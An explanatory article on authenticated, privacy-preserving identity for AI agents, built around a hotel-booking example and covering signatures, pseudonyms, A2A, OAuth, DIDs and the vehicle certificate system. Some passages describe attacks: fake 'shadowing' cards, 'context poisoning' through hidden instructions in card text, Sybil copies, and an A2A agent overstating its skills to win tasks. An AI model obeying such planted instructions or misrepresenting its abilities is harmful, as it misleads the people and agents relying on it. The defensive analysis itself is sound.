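# Authenticated, privacy-preserving identity for AI agents that deal with one another

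## Why agents need credentials, and how credentials can track people

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as searching, writing to strangers, filling in forms and spending money. Agents from different companies have begun to deal with one another, and each has to work out how far to trust a program it has no record of. Researchers who work on agent identity study how an agent can prove the few facts that matter to the other agent, such as that a known company runs it or that it may spend up to a certain sum, and how others can shut out an agent that cheats. Most of their tools come from cryptography and from four decades of research on privacy. The privacy research matters because a reliable way of recognizing agents can also be used to track the people who use them, unless its designers take care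 to prevent it.

Hotel booking is a good example of how the problem arises. In July 2026 the chains Radisson and Motel 6 launched apps inside ChatGPT. *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both apps stop at finding a room, and cites Accenture research showing that only 9% of people want AI to buy for them. Companies are still moving towards booking by agent. By August Google had begun a limited test of it for hotels with US users, according to *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units* (Corry, 2026). In September Booking.com introduced Lola, which can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026). Hotels are acquiring agents too, and some already use AI to answer calls to the front desk, according to *What role will AI play in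 travel and hospitality?* (Marketplace, 2026).

Suppose a traveler asks her agent to find a room in a city where she is going for medical treatment. The room needs a refrigerator because her medicine has to stay cold. One developer built her agent, and other developers built the agents that answer inquiries for three hotels in the city, the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar. She accepts that her agent has to mention the refrigerator to each hotel, but she does not want the hotels, or a data broker that buys from them, to pool what each has learned. On the same evening, another agent, whose messages look just like her agent's, is reserving rooms at all three hotels and will never pay for any of them. A reseller or a competitor may be running it, or it may only be malfunctioning.

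An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, as distinct from the model underneath it. Its operator is the company or person that runs the instance and could stop it. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for, here the traveler. The distinction between instance and model matters because, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems*, two copies of one model can behave very differently. The copies' users may have given them different instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked one of them.

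The hotels' evening makes three demands on any system of agent identity, close to the ones with which Chan and colleagues open their paper:

- Verification. The Alder has to check that a real, accountable operator stands behind an inquiry, and the traveler's agent has to check that it has reached the Alder and not a fake that collects card numbers.
- Exclusion. The hotels have to be able to refuse the agent that hoards rooms, preferably before it reaches a hotel it has not yet tried.
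- Responsibility. If forty rooms stand empty because of it, someone has to be able to find the party that should pay.

Ordinary web accounts do little to solve these problems. A hotel's booking service typically gives each customer's software an API token, a secret string that works much like a password. Chan and colleagues note that such a token identifies a user or device to only one service. If the Alder cancels the hoarder's token, the hoarder can move on to the Birch. Adding the name of the AI system to each request does not help either, because any attacker can copy a name.

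### How a stranger checks a signature

An attacker cannot easily copy a digital signature. The cryptographer David Chaum explained such signatures without mathematics in *Security Without Identification* (1985). In his example, someone pairs off a list of English words at random and prints the pairs as a codebook in two halves. The front half gives the code word for each plain word, and the back half turns code words back into plain words. The owner keeps the front half secret and gives the back half to anyone who asks. To sign a message, she translates it with the front half. If a reader looks up the result in the back half and gets a sensible sentence, the owner of the front half must have written it.

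The secret half is the private key, the published half is the public key, and together they form a key pair. With a paper codebook, a patient reader could re-sort the back half to recover the front. Real systems prevent this by using very large numbers instead of words, with procedures that are quick to run forward but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse without the private key.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of a certain private key signed a certain message. The hoarder can make a key pair in a moment too, so the Alder needs a certificate. This is a short statement, such as "the holder of this public key is an agent that company X operates", signed by a party the Alder already trusts, called a certificate authority. A public key infrastructure (PKI) includes the certificate authorities, the rules for checking applicants, the chain by which one authority vouches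 for another, and the means of withdrawing certificates that should no longer be trusted. Web browsers rely on one whenever they connect to a secure site. "Credential" is a broader term for any signed statement about its holder that a stranger can check. The party that signs it is the issuer, and the party that checks it is the verifier.

At the Alder, the hotel's agent first checks the authority's signature on the certificate, using its stored copy of the authority's public key. It then sends a fresh random number, which the traveler's agent signs with its own private key. A thief who had copied the certificate could not sign the number, because the certificate does not contain the private key.

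### One permanent name

The simplest system built from these parts gives every agent one certificate, containing one permanent name, to use everywhere. An authority checks the operator once and issues the certificate. Verification then works as just described. Exclusion uses a shared list. The Alder reports the hoarder's name, and the Birch and the Cedar refuse any agent with that name. This works as long as the authority does not give the same operator a new name after every ban. To establish responsibility, the authority looks up which operator received the name. This system meets all three demands at little expense and with old technology.

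This arrangement puts the traveler's privacy at risk. Chaum illustrated it in 1985 with a cardholder who shows the number 845 to every organization, and he noted in the caption that 845 lets the organizations collect all their records into a dossier. If the traveler's agent used that number, each hotel would log its request under 845. The agent might ask the Alder for a refrigerator to store medicine, the Birch how far the hotel is from the cancer clinic, and the Cedar for the cheapest rate that allows the stay to be extended at short notice. Each log reveals little by itself, but anyone who matched them by number could infer that the traveler is a cancer patient who is short of money and unsure how long her treatment will last. Encrypting the messages would not prevent this, because the hotels are their intended readers.

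None of these entries contains her legal name, but they can still be traced to her. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), guidance from the board that oversees the internet's technical architecture, warns that recipients could link all of a party's communications over time if it keeps using the same certificate. It adds that a website that never asks visitors who they are may still identify them by matching its logs against those of a site that does. Once the traveler shows her passport at the Alder's front desk, anyone who matches the Alder's entries with those at the Birch and the Cedar can attach her name to all of them.

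For completed bookings, hotels can already largely match guests by email address or card number, as Chaum observed of names and birth dates in 1985. A permanent name for an agent would let them match inquiries too. An agent can put detailed questions to twenty hotels to book one room, and all twenty conversations would go into the same file. These conversations also reveal more than a browsing history would. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Heather Flanagan, who writes on digital identity, contrasts knowing that someone looked at several airline websites with knowing that she told an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Chan and colleagues favor IDs for agents but concede that outsiders could record the IDs to track people, much as cookies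 do from site to site. They recommend only limited experiments, with services still open to agents that carry no ID.

The conflict isn't only a result of careless design. To refuse an agent for what it did at the Alder, the Birch must be able to learn that the same source was behind both actions. But the Birch must not be able to make that connection for the traveler's agent if the traveler's needs are to stay unpooled. A system can meet both requirements only by treating the two agents differently. It must connect the hoarder's actions after somebody has established that it is a hoarder, and never connect the traveler's. Chaum thought such systems were possible. He took the organizations' concerns seriously, writing that everyone pays indirectly when people misuse checks, credit or insurance. He proposed that each person use a different number with each organization, such as 451 at one and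 314 at another. Each person would be limited to one number per organization and accountable for abuse under any of them.

The hotels' own agents don't need this protection. A hotel is a business with a public name, so it loses no privacy by signing everything with one well-known key, as organizations do in Chaum's scheme.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of privacy often use "anonymous" to mean several different things. Cooper and colleagues, and Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, define these separately. Each definition depends on who is observing and what they know.

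The traveler is identified if the observer knows who she is. She is pseudonymous if she goes by a name other than her real ones, such as 845. Using a pseudonym does not guarantee any particular degree of privacy. Pfitzmann and Hansen also class a social security number as a pseudonym, one that represents a person in every context. She is anonymous if the observer cannot single her out from her anonymity set, the group of people who might equally have acted. Two of her actions are unlinkable if the observer cannot tell, with enough confidence to be useful, whether they are related.

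Anonymity without unlinkability is common and easily lost. Before she checked in anywhere, the traveler was anonymous among all the people whose agents wrote to hotels that night, but 845 linked her three inquiries, so one slip at one hotel exposed them all. Unlinkability is the stronger property. Pfitzmann and Hansen consider two messages unlinkable when the probability that they share a sender is close to one divided by the number of possible senders. If a thousand agents are looking for rooms and the credentials give no clue, an inquiry at the Alder and another at the Birch have about one chance in a thousand of coming from the same agent. If both mention refrigerated medicine, and only four agents that night have any reason to, the chance is nearer one in four, even with a perfect credential.

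Complete anonymity would not suit the traveler either. The Alder has to hold the room for somebody, and Pfitzmann and Hansen remark that two-way communication needs some kind of identifier. The traveler could use one pseudonym for everything, one for each hotel (enough to collect loyalty points at the Alder), or a new one for every transaction. The more narrowly she uses each pseudonym, the harder it is to link her transactions, but it also becomes harder to recognize a hoarder who comes back.

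### Who is asking, and what it may do

Much of the pressure to name agents comes from confusing authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, with authorization, which establishes what the requester may do. As Flanagan observes, knowing which software is asking helps very little in deciding whether to grant the request, and a service can confirm that an agent has the authority to act without learning who gave it that authority. The Alder mostly needs to know whether an agent may commit someone to three nights at a given price. For some purposes it doesn't need a name at all. Pfitzmann and Hansen describe attaching funds to a pseudonym to cover claims against its holder, and a deposit on each reservation would stop most hoarding, whoever was behind it. A deposit does less against an agent that tries to corrupt the hotel's own agent, where the damage may be many times the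 price of a room. The hotel then needs some way to reach the operator, and for this Pfitzmann and Hansen describe a broker who knows the holder's real identity and discloses it only under conditions fixed beforehand.

An ordinary certificate has to be shown, and it carries the same number each time. An agent can instead prove its authority without giving a name by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the usual example, someone wants to convince a color-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, are different. The friend puts the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and brings them out again. The other person then says whether he swapped them. Someone who was guessing would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. The friend ends up convinced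 that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red. A similar method that uses numbers could let the traveler's agent prove that it has a valid certificate from a recognized authority without revealing which certificate it holds.

Recent designs for agents have mostly put recognition first. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, presents persistent, portable credentials as the way for an agent's identity to travel across contexts, which is handy for a hotel and is also the very habit Cooper and colleagues warn about. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls what is known of an agent in one domain its partial identity, allows it to withhold attributes there, and defines its total identity as the union of these parts over the set D of all domains:

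identity(X) = ⋃ { (d, partial identity of X in d) : d ∈ D, X active in d }

The privacy risk arises when X has the same identifier in every domain, because any group of hotels can then match their records on X and compute their share of the union. *AgentDID* (2026), which proposes a scheme for authenticating agents without a central authority, leaves privacy to future work but notes that information exchanged in repeated checks across several parties can reveal sensitive aspects of an agent's behavior.

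### The precedent on the road

Engineers have met this conflict before, in cars. In vehicle-to-vehicle communication, or V2V, each car broadcasts its position, speed and recent path by radio up to ten times a second, so that cars nearby can warn their drivers of a collision. The receiving car has never encountered the sender and has a moment to decide whether to believe it. False messages would do lasting damage, because drivers who get too many false warnings will switch the system off. So every message carries a signature, and the receiver checks it before acting. If a car always signed with the same certificate, however, anyone with radio receivers along the road could follow it, and most private cars have a single registered owner. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe the American answer, the SCMS, which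 supplies each car with many short-lived certificates to rotate through. (V2X extends V2V to messages between cars and anything else on the road.)

The vehicle system closely resembles the hotel case. Strangers have to trust signed messages immediately, the system has to cut off senders that misbehave, and it has to protect the people behind the machines from both eavesdroppers and the organizations that issue the certificates. Brecht and colleagues planned for 300 million vehicles and about 300 billion certificates a year, so they had to design for efficiency from the start. Their stated privacy goal is only that V2V should not add to the risk of being tracked. Someone who records every message a car sends can always reconstruct its route, whatever certificates it uses. The equivalent for agents would be a credential that reveals no connection between two inquiries beyond what the inquiries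 themselves reveal.

Agents differ from cars in two ways. A car's safety message contains little besides the car's position and motion, whereas the traveler's inquiry has to mention her medicine. And a car that causes a crash has a license plate and usually a driver in it. The agent that emptied forty hotel rooms has neither, so its credentials have to make it traceable, as a plate does for a car.

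## How agents from different developers verify each other

The certificate that the traveler's agent shows the Alder could cover the model, the agent instance that sent the inquiry, the operator, or the traveler as the principal. A certificate for the model might state, for instance, that the agent runs on a version that passed certain safety tests. A certificate can easily be genuine but leave out what the hotel needs to know. The Alder can't bill anyone for an empty room if it knows only the model, and a certificate naming the traveler doesn't show whether an attacker has taken over her agent.

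In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues attach an ID to each instance of an AI system. They define an instance by its context window, which is the text the model has in view, and the user who started it. For most purposes an instance is one chat session, but a user who asks the system to regenerate a reply also creates a new instance. An ID consists of an identifier, which is a string that refers only to that instance, and a set of attributes. The attributes can be anything the other side might want to know, such as the company that runs the instance, test results for its model, earlier incidents, and the IDs of other instances that it started or that started it.

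A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguished this ID from two things it can carry, identity binding and certification. Identity binding authenticates a legal person or company and links it to an agent or to the agent's actions. The link need not be public. An intermediary could keep it and disclose it only for legal action, or the agent could reveal only that some real person answers for it. Certification covers claims about how an agent works, such as which tools it can use, how closely a human supervises it, and whether it deletes sensitive information after use. So the ID identifies the instance, the binding links it to an operator or a principal, and certificates cover the rest, including the model.

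*AI Identity* splits the instance into a configuration (the standing instructions and tools) and a workload (the process currently running on a particular machine). Thousands of workloads can run from one configuration at once. The split matters in practice because the most mature standards identify only the workload.

### Copies, subagents and new models

Three ordinary events show how far the four levels can come apart.

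| Event | Model | Agent instance | Operator | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the agent | Same | New | Same, unless the copy runs elsewhere | Same, unless someone else uses the copy |
| The agent starts a subagent | May differ | New | May differ | Same |
| The operator replaces the model overnight | New | Depends on the definition | Same | Same |

Suppose the hoarder's operator runs forty copies of one agent. If all forty share a private key, the hotels can't tell them apart, so a ban on one copy applies to all of them. That works against the hoarder, but an honest operator with one malfunctioning copy would lose its whole business too. If each copy has its own key, the hotels see forty unrelated agents with valid IDs and clean records. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent ones. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* assumes in its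 threat model that attackers can copy models and register valid identifiers at negligible cost, so an ID that identifies only the instance leaves the hotels open to this attack. To keep the hoarder out, the hotels have to ban the operator, whose legal identity is harder to duplicate.

The traveler's agent might also hand part of the search to a subagent from another developer. The Alder then receives an inquiry from an instance the traveler has never heard of, run by a company she has no contract with. Chan and colleagues proposed linking the ID of such a "descendant" to that of its "ancestor". *AI Identity* adds the rule that no step in the chain may widen permissions. If the traveler allows her agent to spend $600, the agent can authorize the subagent to spend $600 or less. Both ideas work only if the Alder can check every link. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding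 Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a formal result that one unverifiable agent in the chain undermines verification of every agent after it. Linking also reduces the traveler's privacy. If three subagents write to the three hotels and each carries the ancestor's ID, the hotels can again use a shared ID to pool their records.

Replacing the model overnight is the least visible of the three events. The instance stays the same under the 2024 definition, because the user and the conversation have not changed. The 2025 paper defines an instance as an instantiation of a particular model, which suggests that the replacement creates a new instance. A certificate issued on Monday may state that the agent's model resisted attempts to manipulate it. If the model is replaced that night, the certificate's signature will still be valid on Tuesday, even though the certificate describes a model that is no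 longer in use.

An issuer could include in an agent's identity document a hash of its model, a short number computed from the model's files that changes if anything in them changes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* objects that the hash has no effect unless something compares it with the model that is running. The paper proposes measuring an agent's behavior over time and comparing it with that of the model the agent declared. An easier precaution is to let certificates about models expire within a day or so, which limits how long an outdated claim can circulate but does not catch an operator who lies at each renewal.

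### Reading the hotel's card

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for messages between agents built by different companies. Google introduced it in 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now governs it. Version 1.0 was finalized around March 2026 and is the current version as of September 2026.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent that answers requests to make an Agent Card available, normally as a file at a fixed address on its website. The card gives the agent's name, its skills, the address for messages, and the ways a caller can authenticate. It identifies only the answering agent, and the protocol does not require a card from the calling agent.

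When the traveler's agent fetches the card over an encrypted connection, it can be confident that it has reached the server that controls that domain name. The domain may still not belong to the hotel, because anyone can register a name that looks like the Alder's. A signature on the card can help, but the specification makes signing optional. To check a signature, the agent removes it from the card, puts the rest into a standard order so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and uses the provider's public key to test the signature against those bytes.

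How much a valid signature on an agent's card proves depends on where the key comes from. The agent checking the card may use a key from its own store or fetch one from a web address given in the signature. A forger can sign a fake card and include the address of his own key, so an agent that uses that key without checking who controls the address has established only that the forger signed the card. Ghumare (2026) likewise writes in *A2A v1.0* that a signature protects the card against alteration, and that whether to trust the organization behind the key is a separate decision.

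Ghumare also relays two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks described. In "shadowing", a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the address messages go to. In "context poisoning", the card's descriptions contain hidden instructions, which the visiting agent reads into its own prompt. Checking the signature against a known key stops the first attack, but not the second if the hotel, or somebody who broke into its systems, wrote and signed the text.

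So far, the traveler's agent has revealed only the network address from which it fetched the card. It may be unable to continue, because many cards are faulty. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organizations that publish a card, but a standard client could read the cards of only ten.

### Showing who is asking

An A2A server must authenticate incoming requests using the methods declared in its Agent Card. The choices are an API key, HTTP authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, and mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. The specification leaves each server's operator to decide whose credentials to accept and what an authenticated agent may do.

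OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing her password. The traveler logs in to an authorization server, perhaps one that belongs to the company behind her agent, and approves a list of permissions called scopes. The server gives her agent an access token, which the agent attaches to its requests. The Alder then checks that the token comes from an authorization server it accepts, is meant for the Alder, hasn't expired, and has scopes that cover the request.

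If these checks succeed, the Alder knows that a server it trusts granted those permissions, but not whether the agent is using them as the traveler wished. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the scopes that agent protocols currently standardize are coarse. A scope like "make bookings" covers forty rooms as well as one. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) likewise treats OAuth and related protocols as ways of identifying an agent that don't determine which individual actions it may take. A thief who copies an ordinary token can also use it, unless the server has tied it to a key that only the agent holds.

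The token usually leaves two identifiers in the Alder hotel's log, one for the agent's software and one for the traveler's account. If the authorization server gives every hotel the same account number for her, the hotels can use it to match their records. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, can prevent this with "pairwise" identifiers. The server gives each hotel a different number for the same person, much as Chaum proposed in 1985, so the hotels cannot match the numbers. The authorization server still can, because it knows every hotel for which it issued her a token.

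The standards are still changing. OAuth 2.1, the successor to OAuth 2.0 (2012), already underlies authorization in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to reach tools and data. But *AIP* (2026), a proposal for verifiable delegation across MCP and A2A, still listed OAuth 2.1 as a draft in March 2026. The standards also aren't always used. *AIP* cites a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication.

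A workload identity doesn't involve the traveler. When the operator's machines start the booking agent, a local identity service checks details of the new process, such as the machine and cloud account it runs on, and issues it a short-lived certificate. The agent uses the certificate to open a mutual TLS connection to the Alder. SPIFFE is the best-known system of this kind. WIMSE, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, is developing standards for workload identity across systems, and *AIP* lists another draft from early 2026 that applies WIMSE to AI agents.

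The certificate proves that the inquiry comes from a process that the operator's infrastructure recognizes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* notes that it doesn't show which model is running inside that process. The overnight change of model would leave the certificate unchanged. *AI Identity* adds that the certificate doesn't guarantee what the process will do next.

How much a workload certificate exposes depends on the name in it, which the operator chooses. If every booking agent at company X carries the name "booking agent, company X", the certificate doesn't distinguish the traveler from the company's other customers. If the name also includes an instance number, the three hotels can match her inquiries for as long as that instance runs. The broad name protects her better, but it leaves the Alder with crude remedies when an agent misbehaves. The Alder can refuse everything from company X, or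 ask company X to find the culprit and trust its account of the outcome.

Most companies do not yet face this choice. *AI Identity* reports that 21.9% of organizations treat their agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. When agents share a key, even their operator may be unable to tell which one made a booking.

### Checking that the traveler agreed

To show that she wants the room, the traveler can sign a delegation, a statement such as "the agent with this public key may book up to three nights at up to $150 a night, before Friday". A workload certificate doesn't show this, nor does a token that the operator obtained for itself. The Alder's agent checks her signature, uses a random number as before to confirm that the traveler's agent holds the matching private key, and checks that the booking is within her limits.

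Payment companies have gone furthest in verifying agents from different developers. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the user's approval in signed "mandates". Each mandate includes a hash of the transaction it approves, so nobody can use it to approve a different one. A thief might still submit the same mandate twice, so Lan and colleagues, cited in *Provable Authority*, have proposed that each mandate should work only once. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates the agent to the merchant.

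A valid delegation proves that the holder of a particular key approved specific terms for a particular agent. The Alder still needs a bank or another issuer to confirm whose key it is. The traveler may also have tapped "approve" without reading the terms, or the agent may have misunderstood her and booked a room that meets every written limit but has no refrigerator. *AI Identity* lists verifying intent among the gaps that no current technology closes.

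Subagents make verification even harder. OAuth handles one step of delegation well, according to *AI Identity*, but no deployed standard lets a stranger check a chain of several steps. If the traveler's agent passes the booking to a subagent, the Alder may be able to verify that the subagent works for somebody's agent, but not that the traveler authorized it.

This step reveals the most about her. The delegation contains her public key, and if she signs with the same key for every hotel, the key identifies her as well as her name would. The delegation also contains a signed list of the terms she would accept, including her highest price, which she would hardly want the hotel to see while the two agents are negotiating. She could use a new key for each hotel, but an issuer would have to vouch for each one. Credentials that hide their holder can solve much of this by letting the agent prove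 that it has a sufficient delegation without showing the delegation itself. However, the hotel may want to keep the delegation as evidence in case of a dispute.

### Identifiers without a central issuer

All of these steps rely on an issuer that the Alder already recognizes. Two research prototypes try to reduce that reliance by recording identifiers on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly and no single party can easily rewrite. Both use decentralized identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. Whoever controls an agent can create its identifier without a company having to assign one. They make a key pair, and the identifier leads to a public document containing the public key.

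In *AgentDID*, each agent has one such identifier, and issuers sign credentials about its model, tools and regulatory compliance. The issuer confirms the model by giving the agent a new prompt and checking the answer for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the developer has built into the model's output. When the traveler's agent meets the Alder's, it signs its credentials together with a random number from the Alder. The Alder looks up her agent's public key on the blockchain, checks the signature, and checks that each credential belongs to this agent, has not expired and comes from an issuer on the Alder's own list.

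Two further checks test the agent's present state. The first is a small task. In the prototype's example, the agent summarizes a text, fetches today's date and computes a hash of the text. A correct and prompt answer shows that the agent is online and that its tools work. In the second check, both agents hash the conversation so far and compare the results, which reveals whether either has lost part of it. These checks would catch an agent that had crashed or lost its memory. They wouldn't reliably catch a replaced model, because any competent model can summarize a text, and the watermark test takes place only when the issuer signs the credential. Two agents from different companies also can't compare everything in their contexts. The hash has to leave out the traveler's private instructions, because the Alder doesn't and shouldn't have them.

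Registering an identifier took 15.37 seconds and would have cost $0.88 at average Ethereum prices over the year to November 2025. The authentication step took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain, and the whole exchange took about 13.5 seconds. The total stayed about the same when fifty pairs of agents ran the protocol at once. This delay is acceptable for finding a traveler a room but too long for a car deciding whether to brake.

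Privacy is the weaker side of the design. The identifier is meant to be a stable reference across systems, so every hotel sees the same one. The traveler could register a separate identifier for each of twenty hotels, at a total cost of $17.60, but her agent would then need a new set of credentials for each. (Some other kinds of DID are derived from the key alone and skip the blockchain, which removes the fee and leaves the problem of the credentials.)

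*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that anyone who steals an agent's private key can use it to sign the output of any program. The paper's system, BAID, therefore uses the agent's program itself as its identity. The agent's owner publishes a hash of the program on the blockchain. The agent runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that executes a program and produces a proof that this exact program gave the stated result. The other party can check the proof quickly, without rerunning the program or seeing its private data.

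BAID proves things in sequence. It begins with the person at the controls. The device turns a picture of her face into a list of 128 numbers, v, and compares it with a stored list, w. The proof shows that

(v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖) ≥ τ

where the left side measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction and τ is the threshold for a match. Neither list leaves the device. The next proof shows that the agent's configuration matches the hash on the blockchain. After that, every turn of the conversation gets a proof of its own, which includes a check of the proof before it, so nobody can drop or reorder a turn unnoticed.

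On an Apple M1 computer, generating the proof about the face took 15 seconds, and the one about the configuration took 31. Proving each turn of conversation took 38 to 40 seconds, so a three-turn exchange with the Alder would need about two minutes and 43 seconds of proving. Checking each proof takes only 14 to 93 milliseconds. Registering a user took 390,325 units of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computing work, and registering an agent took 507,763. At the prices assumed in *AgentDID*, that comes to about $6 for a user and $8 for an agent.

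In the design that Lin and colleagues describe, the language model runs on a remote service, and BAID proves only that the model's replies came from that service's server. The program around the model can't change without detection, but the company that hosts the model can replace the model and every proof will still pass. The face proof covers only the comparison, not the camera, so it doesn't protect against someone feeding the device a false picture.

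BAID also makes public which agents belong to the same user. A user can register without giving her legal name, because an institution that has checked her identity supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it did so. But her record on the blockchain lists every agent bound to her, and each agent's identifier incorporates hers. If a hotel links that record to her passport at check-in, anyone it tells can look up all of her agents. The seller's agent in BAID's example, which advises people on buying laptops, belongs to a business, which doesn't need this privacy.

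### Whose issuers count

Both prototypes work without a company that assigns identifiers, but someone still has to vouch for an agent. In *AgentDID* the Alder keeps a list of issuers, and the security proof assumes that those issuers do their work correctly. In BAID an institution checks each user. If the traveler's agent comes from a developer in Seoul and the Alder relies on issuers in Ohio, one side needs a reason to trust the other's issuer. Each of the several ways to arrange this gives someone the power to exclude an operator.

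With a common root, one authority certifies all the issuers and every agent stores that authority's public key, so verification is simple even for a three-room guesthouse. But whoever runs the root, or a government with power over it, can cut off an operator from every hotel at once. A large payment network could end up in this position without anyone planning it. If most hotels came to insist on Visa's protocol, Visa would in effect decide, through its terms for agents, which agents could book a room.

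A registry is a directory of recognized agents or issuers. "Curated catalogs" are one way of finding agents in A2A, but Ghumare points out that there is no standard registry, so each company has to build or buy an index. The keeper of a catalog can exclude an operator by leaving it out. No keeper can do this on a blockchain, so the registry filters very little, since the hoarder can pay $0.88 like everyone else. If the designers add an identity check to keep the hoarder out, as in BAID, the institutions that perform the check gain the power to exclude.

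Each verifier can also keep its own list of trusted issuers. This would spread power most widely if verifiers chose for themselves, because the Alder could trust an issuer that the Birch rejects. But a small hotel has neither the time nor the knowledge to assess issuers in other countries, and would probably take its list from its booking software. Web browsers have a similar concentration of power. Each browser maker keeps a list of accepted certificate authorities, and since most people use one of a few browsers, websites need certificates from authorities that those browsers' makers accept. In 2017, Google decided that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, and websites that used them had to replace them.

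Brecht and colleagues describe a less familiar approach, used in the vehicle system. If someone stole a root authority's key, millions of cars would have to stop trusting that root without visiting a workshop. The designers therefore created a small group of electors, who are outside the certificate chain and aren't involved in checking everyday messages. The electors sign ballots that can add or remove a root authority or another elector. Each car holds the electors' public keys and accepts a ballot if it has valid signatures from a quorum. With 2n + 1 electors and a quorum of n + 1, an attacker with n stolen elector keys can't install a false root, and the remaining electors can vote out the compromised ones. For example, when n = 1, there are three electors and any two can act.

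Agents need this kind of recovery less than cars do, because an operator can send its agents a new list of roots in minutes. The division of power matters more to them, because no company or government could remove an issuer alone, and every removal would leave signatures showing who had voted for it. But somebody has to choose the first electors. For American cars, a few manufacturers under one national regulator could plausibly agree on them. Agents have many more developers, in countries that don't share a regulator, and some of the obvious candidates would compete with the companies whose issuers they were judging. A newcomer might also find it as hard to win two votes out of three as to win the approval of a single root. Regional groups of electors that recognize one another's decisions seem more realistic than one worldwide group, although a hotel would then have to choose which groups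 to follow.

All four arrangements work badly for people who run their own agents. A traveler who runs an open model on her own computer is both operator and principal, so a certificate that names the operator reveals her identity. She also has no company to vouch for her. If services stopped accepting agents without IDs, which Chan and colleagues advise against, she might not be able to use an agent at all.

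### Genuine credentials, dishonest agents

Chan and colleagues set out four conditions for relying on an ID: it must arrive unaltered, come from its claimed author, and belong to the instance that presents it, and the recipient must trust the author. Cryptography can secure the first three, but the fourth is a judgment about an institution. Chan and colleagues add that meeting all four is still not sufficient.

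*Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives an example of that judgment going wrong. The company TRUSTe, now TrustArc, sold privacy seals to websites, often without carrying out the checks that the seals implied. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because a seal was most useful to the sites with the most to hide. An issuer of agent certificates that earns a fee for every approval would also be tempted to skip checks.

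Even a careful issuer can certify only what someone is able to find out. The same paper advises leaving out claims that the science can't support, such as a guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule. A model can respond differently to the same input, and a malicious instruction may compromise an agent after it authenticates, while the agent goes on signing with its genuine key. An agent can also deceive others deliberately without a false identity. *AgentDID* cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave of how an A2A agent can overstate its skills in its card and win every task on offer. The agent that reserves rooms at all three hotels could likewise come from a registered operator, run the program it declares, and hold a valid delegation from a principal who wants the rooms kept empty.

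## Changing pseudonyms: the certificate system designed for cars

Most credentials that agents use today contain an identifier that the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar could use to match the traveler's inquiries. Cars in the SCMS avoid this problem by switching certificates, perhaps every five minutes, so that each car looks to anyone listening like a series of unrelated cars. But an issuer with a list of which certificates went to which car could follow every car in the country, so Brecht and colleagues divided the work of issuing certificates among several organizations, none of which has the whole list.

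Each car has one long-term credential, the enrollment certificate. The car uses it to request short-term pseudonym certificates and never shows it to other cars. A pseudonym certificate contains a public key, the dates it is valid and the kinds of message its holder may send, but nothing that refers to the car or its owner.

*Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (Chen, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a car enrolls. At the factory, the manufacturer installs a key pair in the car's radio unit and registers the public key with an enrollment authority. When the unit goes into service, it signs its enrollment application with the matching private key. The authority accepts only device types that have passed certification.

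### Following one request

A car that needs pseudonym certificates creates a single request, signs it with its enrollment key and encrypts it so that only the registration authority can read it. The request goes through a proxy, which replaces the car's network address with its own, much as a home router does.

The registration authority decrypts the request, checks the enrollment certificate, and checks that the car hasn't already asked for certificates for the same period. It then splits the request into small ones, one per certificate, and attaches encrypted numbers from two linkage authorities, which are needed only if someone later has to revoke the car. It mixes these small requests with those from other cars and sends them to the pseudonym certificate authority. The certificate authority signs a certificate for each small request, encrypts it so that only the car can open it, and sends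 it back. The registration authority sorts the encrypted certificates by car, bundles them by week, and leaves them for the car to download.

| Organization | What it knows | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the proxy | The network address a request came from | The contents of the request |
| Registration authority | The car's enrollment certificate | The car's network address, and the contents of its pseudonym certificates |
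| Pseudonym certificate authority | Every pseudonym certificate it signs | Which car receives it, and which other certificates that car has |
| Each linkage authority | Its own share of the numbers used for revocation | The other share, and so the number that appears in the certificate |

Suppose a roadside receiver records one certificate at 9 a.m., and a receiver across town records a different one at 10. The certificate authority can confirm that it signed both, but cannot tell whether they went to the same car. The registration authority knows which cars have certificates, but has never seen the contents of these two. If the two authorities pooled their records, they could match each certificate to the request that led to it and learn that one car had passed both receivers.

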